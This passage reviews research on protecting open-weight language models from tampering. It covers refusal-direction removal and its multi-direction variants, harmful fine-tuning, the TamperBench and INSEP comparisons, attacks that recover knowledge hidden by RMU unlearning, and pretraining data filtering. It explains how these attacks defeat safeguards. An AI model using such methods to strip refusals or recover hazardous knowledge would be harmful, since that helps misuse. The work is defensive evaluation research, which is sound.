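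In September 2026, Muhamed, Diab and Smith proposed decoy direction optimisation (DDO). According to Brugere and colleagues, DDO plants a strong decoy signal in some of the model's neurons. The attacker's averages pick up the decoy, so the attacker removes it and the real refusal mechanism survives. Bait-and-Recover, by Gao, Xie and colleagues, appeared at about the same time. It also changes the weights and, according to its full title, poisons internal refusal signals to defend against attackers who edit a model. Brugere and colleagues ran their tests before either defence came out, so their comparison covers neither.

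Like the image classifiers that hid their gradients, these defences disrupt the attacker's measurement, but the real refusal mechanism may remain as easy to remove as before once the attacker locates it. Someone with the weights can also check immediately whether an edit has worked by asking the model a question, and can try again if it hasn't. A decoy that works against an attack based on averages may not work against a gradient search like the one Wollschläger and colleagues used, and the published AMRA tests do not include such a search.

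### Attacks on more than one direction

Meanwhile, attackers stopped relying on a single difference in means, which depends only on the centres of two groups and not on their shape. If harmful requests form several clusters, this difference may point between them and miss part of the refusal signal in each. Some newer attacks therefore remove several directions, chosen to cover different kinds of harmful request. Others alter the activations for harmful requests so that their average and spread match those for harmless ones. According to Brugere and colleagues, matching the whole distribution can remove refusals that survive ordinary direction removal.

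They also report that an attack using several directions defeats circuit breakers, which withstand removal of the single standard direction. Xie and colleagues had found a simpler sign of the same weakness in Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Removing the refusal direction computed from the defended model succeeded on only 1.2% of requests, but removing the one computed from the original Llama 3 succeeded on 48.0%. Circuit breakers seem to have disrupted the attacker's estimate of the direction more than the refusal mechanism itself. A tester who computed the direction only from the defended model, as the standard attack does, would have reported nearly perfect protection.

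### Making harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart

The standard attack relies on a gap between harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction. INSEP (Brugere et al., November 2026) trains the model to close that gap while still refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

To measure the separation, the developer works out how far each request's activations extend along the direction. If $m_H$ and $m_S$ are the averages for harmful and harmless requests, and $v_H$ and $v_S$ the variances, the separability is

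$$d = \frac{(m_H - m_S)^2}{v_H + v_S}$$

Variance measures how widely values scatter around their average. A gap between group averages is more useful to an attacker when the variance within each group is low. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| | Averages | Variances | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3² / 1 = 9 |
| After training | 2.1 and 2.0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1² / 1 = 0.01 |
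| Before training, with every activation 10 times larger | 40 and 10 | 50 and 50 | 30² / 100 = 9 |

The last row shows why Brugere and colleagues divide by the variances. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by shrinking all its activations, which would not hide anything.

In the examined layer of Llama 3.2 1B, training reduced the gap between the averages from 2.13 to 0.09 and more than tripled the spread. Separability fell from about 15 to less than 0.01.

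At each training step, the developer samples 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and picks the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart along a chosen axis. There are about $10^{37}$ ways to choose 64 requests from 128, but once the requests are sorted along the axis, the best choice is always a run of 64 consecutive requests. That leaves only 4,225 pairs of runs to check, one harmful and one harmless in each pair. The developer then trains the model on the selected requests, so training keeps targeting whatever still distinguishes harmful from harmless ones. This is closer to the adversarial training that held up in image research than to training on a fixed set of examples.

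The model could easily make the two groups overlap by no longer distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, but it would then refuse everything or answer everything. Three further losses prevent this by training the model to repeat its original refusals, to repeat its original answers to harmless requests, and to refuse even when the attacker has prefilled a cooperative opening. The model must therefore still distinguish the two kinds of request, using something other than the difference between their average activations.

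A model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even when both groups have the same average activation. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two harmless ones produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so an attacker who subtracts one average from the other finds no direction to remove. A later layer can still separate the groups, because the two numbers have the same sign for harmful requests and opposite signs for harmless ones.

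A simpler method was enough for the trained Llama model. Brugere and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request lay further along a given direction than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. For the standard refusal direction, this fell from 0.997 to 0.488. But another direction, found by accounting for the activations' spread, still separated the two groups almost perfectly, at 0.999.

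Brugere and colleagues tried removing the second direction because it looked like an obvious new target. On the undefended model, this raised the average StrongREJECT score to 0.40, compared with 0.54 for removing the standard direction. On the INSEP model, the score stayed below 0.04 after either edit. The second direction already separated the two groups at the original model's first layer, before the model could have done much processing. Brugere and colleagues concluded that this direction tracks what a request is about and does not encode the decision to refuse. They did not identify what encodes that decision.

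INSEP was tested on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores across the eight.

| Attack | Undefended | INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard direction removal | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Removal that also shifts the activations by a fixed amount | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Removal of several directions | 0.42 | 0.11 |
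| Automated search for the best edit | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Prefilling | 0.34 | 0.04 |

The automated search was the strongest attack on every undefended model but one of the weakest on models defended with INSEP, probably because it searches over edits built on the difference in means. INSEP ranked first in its designers' comparison of seven defences. It preserved general ability well on most models, but Phi-4 with INSEP refused about 22% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

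Some of this protection comes from ordinary safety training. After standard direction removal, the score on Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.80 with no defence, 0.05 with the full method, and 0.38 when Brugere and colleagues dropped only the separability loss. About half of the improvement comes from training the model to repeat its refusals and resist prefilling, and a large part comes from the separability loss.

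INSEP is trained to reduce separability at the last token of the request, so it is weaker against attackers who also use earlier tokens. When the attacker could use the four tokens before it as well, the worst-case score on Llama 3.2 1B was 0.33, still well below the undefended model's 0.80. Training on all five positions lowered this to 0.13 but took more than three times as many steps. Removing several directions was the strongest attack on four of the eight INSEP models, and Brugere and colleagues note that their loss does not directly act on those directions. They suggest reducing separability along several directions jointly, but have not tried it.

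The attackers in the INSEP tests recomputed the refusal direction on each defended model, mostly from requests similar to those in INSEP's training data. Using a different set of requests in one test gave the attacker no advantage. But no attacker used gradients to search the defended model for a new direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues do, and none tried the attack that matches whole distributions. Brugere and colleagues say that INSEP makes attacks that depend on an estimate harder, but they do not claim that it stops every attacker. They expect attackers to develop weight edits based on non-linear estimates of refusal, which would not be limited to a single direction.

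INSEP gave almost no protection against harmful fine-tuning in a small test on Llama 3.2 1B, where 100 steps brought the StrongREJECT score to 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it. Brugere and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a separate threat and left it out of their main comparison, but anyone who downloads the weights can use either fine-tuning or direction removal.

All the INSEP figures come from its designers, who did not release the defended models. Outside testers broke circuit breakers and TAR by attacking the models published with those defences. To attack INSEP, they would first have to train a protected model themselves, and if the attack succeeded, their copy might have been weaker than the original.

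## Two side-by-side tests of the defences in 2026

Each team that built a defence chose its own models, attacks and judge, so nobody could tell from the papers which defence worked best. In 2026 two teams put many defences through the same tests. Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench in February and later published it at KDD, a data-mining conference. It attacks models mainly by fine-tuning them. In November, Brugere and colleagues compared their own defence, INSEP, with six others, attacking the models mainly by editing their weights without training.

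### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with a built-in defence: circuit breakers (RR), LAT, ReFAT, TAR or contrastive representation learning (CRL). CRL trains a model to represent harmful requests so similarly that it struggles to answer any of them in detail.

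Six of the nine attacks used harmful fine-tuning. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless text, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident, and the last was an embedding-space attack. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the researchers ran their 40 search trials and kept the most harmful result within the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro score. They ran the embedding-space attack with only one fixed configuration because each run took seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning attack, so its comparatively mild results may understate how harmful it can be.

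Every model's worst StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models was a kind of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that also contain jailbreak wording. It averaged 0.84, but plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 to 0.82, so an attacker would lose little by using it instead. In smaller trials on larger models, harmful fine-tuning reached 0.86 on Qwen3 32B and 0.93 on Llama 3 70B.

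The smallest models scored somewhat lower. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 under the malicious attacks, and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing, not because it was more resistant. It refused 12% of the time, about as often as the larger model, which refused 10% of the time.

After malicious attacks, models defended with RR, LAT and ReFAT refused 9–13% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended Llama 3 8B. CRL helped against accidental damage, with an average score of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under malicious attacks, both models averaged 0.85, with worst scores of 0.87 and 0.88.

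An earlier TamperBench abstract called CRL, under the name Triplet, "a leading alignment-stage defense". The KDD version omits this claim. Two of the benchmark's authors, Samuel Simko and Zhijing Jin, helped design CRL, so the team was not entirely neutral, though the final results do not favour CRL.

TAR did best of the five. It cut the worst score by 0.12, to about 0.76, and the model still refused 38% of the time after malicious attacks. A second automated judge gave it an average score of 0.41 under those attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. But before any attack, the TAR model answered only about 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Guessing would score about 10%, since each question has ten options. Some of the loss came from formatting, as 22% of the TAR model's replies didn't give a letter. More generous marking of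 the same replies by a language model raised the score only to 24%.

The limit on lost ability does not correct for this, because it is set relative to each model's own score before the attack. An attack on the undefended Llama 3 8B had to leave it with an MMLU-Pro score of about 41%, while an attack on the TAR version only had to leave about 16%. Without any limit, the search had produced models too damaged to be much help to an attacker, including a Qwen3 8B whose score fell from 59% to 18%. The TAR model scored about that low before any attack, and honest users would get the same damaged model.

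### Retrained defences and a weaker attacker

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and to Qwen3 8B. They used the settings from each defence's paper and repeated the attacks and searches. The table gives the average score under malicious attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Reduces how much one step of harmful fine-tuning would help an attacker | Within 0.04 of undefended on two models |
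| CRL | Makes harmful requests hard to tell apart | Within 0.04 of undefended on two models |
| RSN-Tune | Trains only the neurons most involved in refusing | Within 0.04 of undefended on two models |
| SDD | Trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text | Within 0.04 of undefended on two models |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on instruction-trained Llama, no effect on the other two |
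| CTRL | Rewrites training data into more predictable text | Still 0.70 or more, with ability destroyed on Llama |
| T-Vaccine | Does safety training with disturbed activations at chosen layers | Still 0.70 or more, with ability destroyed on Llama |

CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is no better than guessing. CTRL's drop may be due to the training data or settings, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data, without CTRL's rewriting, did similar damage.

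Several of these defences were designed for a weaker attacker, such as a customer who slips harmful examples into the data for a fine-tuning service. Hossain and colleagues therefore weakened the attack to at most 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, and tuned the settings of two defences to resist it. They then searched again for the best attack on each tuned model. Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama base model. A simplified version of TAR, which simulates one step of fine-tuning instead of 64, lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on the instruction-trained Llama.

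Against the full-strength attack, the same tuned models scored at least 0.82. Booster's gain helps a company that can inspect and limit its customers' fine-tuning, but not against someone who has downloaded the weights, because that person chooses the data and the number of steps.

### The INSEP comparison

Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase applied seven defences to eight base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. INSEP, ART, AMRA and ReFAT were designed to resist direction removal. RR, LAT and Booster were designed against other threats, and the researchers included them in case their protection carried over.

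They trained each defence three times with different random seeds. Against each trained model they ran three ways of removing refusal directions, an automated search for the best edit, and prefilling. They ran each removal attack on three samples of requests. In total, this gave 33 measurements of harm for each defence on each base model. Repeating the training mattered because some defences gave very different results from one run to the next.

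They also wanted to catch defences that score low on harm because the model no longer works. A second language model judged whether each reply was coherent, whether it directly answered the question, and whether it refused a harmless request. The researchers combined everything into one score:

$$\text{score} = (1 - h) \times \min(c,\, d,\, a) \times \min\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{undefended}}}\right)$$

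Here $h$ is the average StrongREJECT score across the five attacks, $c$ the share of coherent replies, $d$ the share of direct replies, and $a$ the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. Because the formula takes the lowest of the three shares, a model can't make up for incoherent replies by never refusing. In a second version, $h$ is the harm under the most successful attack.

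The results for Qwen 2.5 7B show how much the choice matters.

| Qwen 2.5 7B | Undefended | LAT | AMRA | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard direction removal | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Removal that also shifts the activations | 0.576 | 0.109 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| Removal of several directions | 0.197 | 0.192 | 0.064 | 0.076 |
| Automated search | 0.847 | 0.862 | 0.048 | 0.171 |
| Prefilling | 0.101 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 0.022 |
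| **Average harm** | 0.504 | 0.355 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
| **Worst harm** | 0.847 | 0.862 | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| Replies that directly answer | 98.7% | 83.3% | 52.7% | 99.5% |
| Score using average harm | 0.470 | 0.533 | 0.419 | 0.865 |
| Score using worst harm | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.395 | 0.776 |

LAT's average harm is (0.608 + 0.109 + 0.192 + 0.862 + 0.002) / 5 = 0.355. Its lowest behaviour share is 0.833, for direct answers. It kept 77.5/78.2, or 99.1%, of the undefended model's MMLU score. Its combined score is (1 − 0.355) × 0.833 × 0.991, or about 0.53, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model.

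An attacker who knows which of the five attacks works best can use only that one, though. The automated search scored 0.862 against the LAT model, slightly more than against the undefended one. Using that figure instead of the average gives LAT a score of 0.138 × 0.833 × 0.991, or about 0.11, which is below the undefended model's 0.15. The average was lower because LAT had stopped prefilling almost completely, so it is a poor measure of the risk from such an attacker.

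The same change reorders the defences across all eight base models.

| Defence | Mean score, average harm | Mean score, worst harm |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| RR | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| Undefended | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP's score drops by 7% between the two columns, and LAT's drops by 58%. AMRA rises from last place to third among the defences, mainly because its weaknesses are in the quality of its replies, which counts equally in both columns.

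### Low harm from a broken model

On Qwen 2.5 7B, AMRA let through less harm on average than INSEP, and it would have ranked first in a comparison that reported only harm. But barely half of the model's replies answered the question, and its MMLU score fell from 78.2% to 66.3%. The loss was larger on Gemma 2 2B, where harm was below 0.01 under every attack, but only 17% of replies were direct answers and the MMLU score was 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. When asked a harmless question about making a prank document, an AMRA model produced broken fragments of a document heading.

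Truong had already found a large loss in school mathematics when he tested AMRA on a bigger Gemma model. But he had published no code, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt the method from his paper. They ran it on models he had not tried, so part of the damage may come from settings that don't suit those models. When they later searched for better settings on Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of direct answers rose to 83% and harm stayed below 0.03 under every attack.

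Other defences failed in the same way on particular models. LAT made Llama 3.2 1B refuse nearly nine in ten harmless requests. RR kept harm near 0.01 on Mistral 7B, but only 62% of the model's replies were coherent. With ART, Llama 3.2 1B tended to reply that it wasn't sure what the user was asking. In a check of 500 harmful requests, a detector that looks for refusal phrases missed 163 such evasions. Brugere and colleagues pressed the model further on each of the 163 and never got a harmful answer. Its habit of not answering also affected harmless questions.

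### ReFAT and the undefended model

ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is removed, scored below the undefended model on five of the eight base models. Under standard direction removal, the attack it was designed to resist, harm averaged 0.643 across the eight models with ReFAT and 0.455 with no defence. On Phi-4, harm was 0.819 with ReFAT and 0.097 without it.

Yu and colleagues had found that ReFAT made direction removal far less effective, so the different result from Brugere and colleagues may come from a problem in training. Brugere and colleagues had no released code and used a different set of training requests. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the examples are harmless, which might explain why the defended Phi-4 was easier to attack than the original. Xie and colleagues had a similar failure when they recomputed the direction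 during training, as ReFAT does. ReFAT may work only under fairly particular conditions, which would itself be a weakness in a defence that developers are meant to adopt.

The ranking also depends on averaging harm across attacks. ReFAT lowered harm under the automated search, the strongest attack on every undefended model, from 0.820 to 0.704, but raised it under the four weaker attacks. If the ranking uses the worst attack instead of the average, ReFAT ranks below the undefended model only on OLMo 2 13B. An attacker who knows the best attack would gain slightly less from a ReFAT model, and one who knows only a weaker attack would gain more, so neither result is a reason to use the defence.

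### What tuning the defences changed

Published settings may not suit a new model, so Brugere and colleagues ran a 100-trial search for settings for each of five defences on Qwen 2.5 7B. To save computing, the search used only two attacks, prefilling and removal with a shift. They then tested the three best versions of each defence against all five attacks. The table shows the version of each defence with the highest average-based score. The second column is calculated by applying their formula to the worst attack in their results.

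| Best tuned version | Score, average harm | Score, worst harm |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.949 | 0.93 |
| RR | 0.763 | 0.16 |
| AMRA | 0.743 | 0.73 |
| ART | 0.730 | 0.51 |
| ReFAT | 0.398 | 0.26 |
| Undefended | 0.503 | 0.19 |

Brugere and colleagues describe RR as the best competing defence, but on the worst-case measure it does slightly worse than having no defence. Its harm was below 0.04 under four of the five attacks and 0.824 under the fifth, standard direction removal, which the search had not included. Tuned AMRA does far better than RR, and also better than the other two tuned versions of INSEP, which score 0.63 and 0.66. Each tuned model came from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the gap between RR's score under direction removal and its scores under the other attacks is large.

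The automated search explores edits built on the same difference in means that standard removal uses, so it ought to do at least about as well. But it reached only 0.011 against the tuned RR model, where standard removal reached 0.824, and only 0.033 against ART on Phi-4, where standard removal reached 0.518. The search can evidently get stuck. Brugere and colleagues explain its low score against INSEP by saying that INSEP leaves it nothing to exploit. That may be right, and the other attacks also did poorly against INSEP, but the search's failure alone is weak evidence for this explanation.

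### How the two designs differ

| | TamperBench | INSEP comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Nine, of which eight retrain the weights | Five, of which four edit the weights without training and one prefills the reply |
| Defended models | Existing defended versions of one model, then seven defences retrained on three | Seven defences, all retrained, on up to eight models |
| Ability lost to the defence | Reported separately | Counted in the score |
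| Main summary | Worst case and average, side by side | Average first, worst case in an appendix |
| Testers' stake | Two authors helped design CRL | All designed INSEP |

Testing an existing version of a defence avoids the risk of building it badly, but limits the test to the model it came with. Retraining the defence allows tests on more models but adds that risk. For example, when RR was trained on Qwen 2.5 7B with its published settings, the model's harm under most attacks was almost identical to the undefended model's (such as 0.797 and 0.801 under standard removal). The training seems to have had almost no effect, probably because Zou and colleagues had chosen the settings for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. RSN-Tune likewise gave Hossain and colleagues no measurable benefit, even when they ran its designers' code.

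TamperBench's nine attacks do not include direction removal, the attack ReFAT was made to resist. ReFAT's poor result there shows only that fine-tuning defeats it, and Yu and colleagues never claimed that it would resist fine-tuning. The INSEP comparison includes Booster, a defence against fine-tuning, but its main results do not test Booster against fine-tuning.

Brugere and colleagues tuned INSEP more than the defences they compared it with. They chose its training requests after trying several sets on Llama 3.2 1B, one of the eight test models, and chose its learning rate for different models. They adjusted ART's learning rate on two models and ran the other defences at their published learning rates. INSEP also trains directly against prefilling, which most of the others do not. Adding the same training to ReFAT on Qwen 2.5 7B cut harm under prefilling from 0.53 to 0.20.

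These advantages probably don't account for the whole lead. With prefilling left out of the score, INSEP averages 0.789 and the next defence, ART, averages 0.540, although ART is slightly ahead on Mistral 7B. With an equal search budget on Qwen 2.5 7B, the best tuned INSEP model still beat every rival on both measures. On Mistral 7B, INSEP's average harm was about 0.3, and RR did better on the worst case, but only with a model that often wrote nonsense.

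### Conclusions that hold in both

The most useful overlap between the two studies is a small experiment by Brugere and colleagues on Llama 3.2 1B. They fine-tuned each defended model on harmful examples for 100 steps and compared the result with the most successful weight edit.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Harm after fine-tuning | Harm after the worst edit |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.727 | 0.832 |
| RR | 0.705 | 0.286 |
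| AMRA | 0.716 | 0.527 |
| INSEP | 0.717 | 0.146 |
| Booster | 0.759 | 0.701 |
| ART | 0.762 | 0.049 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.637 |
| LAT | 0.790 | 0.004, by refusing everything |

After fine-tuning, every defence is within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four of the seven are slightly worse, including Booster, which was built to resist fine-tuning. This agrees with TamperBench, where RR, LAT, ReFAT and Booster gave no useful protection against a full-strength fine-tuning attack on larger models. The two teams used different models, training data and versions of the defences, so the result is unlikely to come from either team's mistakes. Brugere and colleagues give the narrow spread as a reason to leave fine-tuning out of their main comparison, but for a developer deciding whether to release weights, the lack of protection is the more important finding.

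Both studies also found defences whose low harm scores came partly from damage to the model's abilities. The clearest cases are TAR in TamperBench and AMRA in the INSEP comparison, where the damage was visible before any attack. Both studies found that tuning a defence can help considerably against the attacks used for tuning. The benefit disappeared for Booster when the attacker trained for longer on more harmful data, and for RR when the attacker switched to standard direction removal.

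The ranking of the defences does not carry over from one test to the other. TamperBench has no results for INSEP, ART or AMRA, and the INSEP comparison has none for TAR or CRL. INSEP's lead against weight edits is large and holds on most of the models tested, but the evidence comes only from the team that developed it.

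## Removing hazardous knowledge by unlearning and data filtering

Fine-tuning broke most of the defences in the two comparisons because the hazardous knowledge was still in the weights. If a model lacked that knowledge, an attacker who removed its refusals would still have to teach it the subject, which takes suitable text and much more training.

Researchers have tried two ways of building a model that lacks hazardous knowledge. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject, while data filtering keeps that subject out of the pretraining data.

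Ideally, an unlearned model would be indistinguishable from one trained without the hazardous text, but checking this directly would require retraining the model from scratch. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more practical test. Unlearning fails this test if an attacker can recover much of the model's score on hazardous questions without changing the weights, or by training the model on text almost unrelated to the subject. In either case the attacker has supplied no hazardous knowledge, so the model must have kept it.

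### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the WMDP questions and an unlearning method now known as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). An early version, called CUT, pushed the model's activations for hazardous text towards those typical of a novice in the subject. The RMU model that outside testers later attacked was trained towards a random target instead.

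As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, the developer fills a list with random numbers between 0 and 1, scales it to length 1 and multiplies it by a constant. The result, $c\mathbf{u}$, stays the same throughout training. If $\mathbf{h}'$ is the trained model's activations for hazardous text, and $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{g}'$ are the original and trained models' activations for ordinary text, the developer minimises

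$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}' - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{g}' - \mathbf{g}\|^2$$

The second term serves the same purpose as the retain loss in circuit breakers. The first term differs from the rerouting loss, which is zero for any activations at a right angle to the original ones. Suppose the original activations for a hazardous sentence are (4, 3) and the random target is (6, 8).

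| Trained model's activations | RMU loss on hazardous text | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), unchanged | 29 | 1 |
| (6, 8), the random target | 0 | 0.96 |
| (−3, 4), at a right angle to the original | 97 | 0 |

In a real model the two methods are more alike than this, because a random target in thousands of dimensions is usually nearly at right angles to any given activations. Both also tend to make the model produce gibberish. But RMU pushes the activations for all hazardous text toward the same target, which turned out to help attackers.

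On Zephyr 7B, an open-weight chat model, the early version cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the hacking questions from 42.9% to 24.9%, close to guessing. The MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the drop was concentrated in subjects near the targets. The model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

Li, Pan and colleagues also ran the GCG attack on a larger model, using one question from each subject. It got the answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. They took this as a sign of resilience. But they intended the unlearning method for hosted models, and stated that it does not stop someone with the weights from teaching the model the hazardous material again.

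### Recovering what RMU had hidden

Łucki and colleagues attacked the released RMU version of Zephyr 7B and two models they had trained for comparison. One used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model away from giving the right answers. The other had ordinary safety training to refuse the hazardous questions. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

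| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the middle layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Adversarial text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Removing the weights that suppress the knowledge | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on five hazardous texts | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing one direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

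Direction removal restored the RMU model's full score without any training. It works on RMU for much the same reason as on refusal. RMU shifts the activations for every hazardous text towards one fixed point, so the shift is similar each time and an attacker can estimate it by averaging and remove it. Refusal training was less vulnerable to this attack than RMU, although RMU is the specialised method.

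Fine-tuning on ten texts from a collection that excludes the hazardous material brought the RMU model's accuracy back to 61.6%. So few texts on other topics could not have taught it the answers. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning, like safety training, mostly hides knowledge instead of removing it.

RMU did well only when the researchers tried to read answers from the model's middle layers. By those layers, the noise has already overwritten the activations, so an observer finds nothing, even though the weights that would have produced the answer are still there. The result therefore doesn't show that RMU removed the knowledge.

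GCG failed in the original tests for a similar reason. Noise in the residual stream disrupts the standard attack, much as hidden gradients disrupted attacks on image classifiers. Łucki and colleagues changed the attack's objective to stopping the model from recognising the subject, and one piece of text then worked across many questions. Some of the texts that recovered the most knowledge still left the model unable to hold a conversation, so a model whose score recovers is not always a usable assistant.

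NPO is a gentler form of gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the hazardous text. It held up better than RMU under every attack that changed the model or its input, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%. Łucki and colleagues thought NPO might remove knowledge more deeply than adding noise does.

The Scale AI testers who had beaten circuit breakers in conversation also attacked an RMU model without needing its weights. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all the automated attacks combined. Łucki and colleagues report that RMU is very sensitive to keywords, which may partly explain the result, since a person can approach a subject without using its usual vocabulary.

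### Tampering as a test of what a model knows

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) stress-tested unlearning in language models. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology, then tried to bring the knowledge back with five text attacks and six attacks that changed the activations or weights. They saved each method's model at eight points in training and added a TAR model released by TAR's designers, for a total of 65 models.

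They summed up each unlearned model before any attack with a single score. If $W$ and $W'$ are the accuracy on hazardous questions before and after unlearning, and $U$ and $U'$ are general ability before and after, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{(W - W') - (U - U')}{W - 0.25}$$

The score is the drop in accuracy on hazardous questions minus the loss in general ability, divided by 0.45, the drop that would reduce the model to guessing. A model that guesses on hazardous questions and loses no ability therefore scores 1. General ability is a weighted average of MMLU, a second set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, which counts for half. Circuit breakers lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 0.70 to 0.26 and ability by 0.01, so their score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or about 0.96. TAR lowered accuracy nearly as much, but it also lowered ability by 0.38, so its score is (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45,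 or about 0.09.

| Llama 3 8B | Hazardous questions, no attack | After the best text attack | After the best tampering attack | MT-Bench, out of 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 | 0 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

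Circuit breakers look almost perfect in the first two columns. Testing with prompts alone would have suggested that the knowledge was gone, but it came back almost completely once the attacker could alter the model. The fine-tuning attacks in the study used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted most of these attacks, but its model had difficulty producing fluent text.

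The study's results suggest that developers can also use tampering to test models whose weights they never intend to release. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best text attack. When the UK's AI Security Institute ran private text attacks that the rest of the team had not seen, this held for 60 of the 65. A short fine-tuning run therefore takes little compute and usually gives a cautious estimate of what some future jailbreak might extract. All of the models came from Llama 3 8B, so the pattern may differ for other base models.

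### Leaving the hazardous text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) concluded that further training of a finished model rarely changes its knowledge deeply, so they applied their defence from the start of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all the text and others on a filtered version.

The filter used a list of technical terms drawn from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. Any document containing at least two of the terms went to a small classifier, which classified its content as hazardous or not. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, which helped keep the filter's computing below 1% of that needed to train the model.

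The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of the text in a final, more specialised phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of that phase's text. Both versions discarded a lot of harmless text, which the researchers preferred to letting hazardous documents through.

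The standard WMDP biology test could barely distinguish knowledge from guessing, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and the unfiltered model scored about 50% when the researchers stopped training it. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder test. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breakers reduced the score slightly more.

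O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading, and general knowledge outside biology. They acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

They then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous biology collection for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breakers, with or without LAT. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, because those models had no hazardous knowledge to regain. Training on unrelated text also restores an RMU model's hazardous knowledge.

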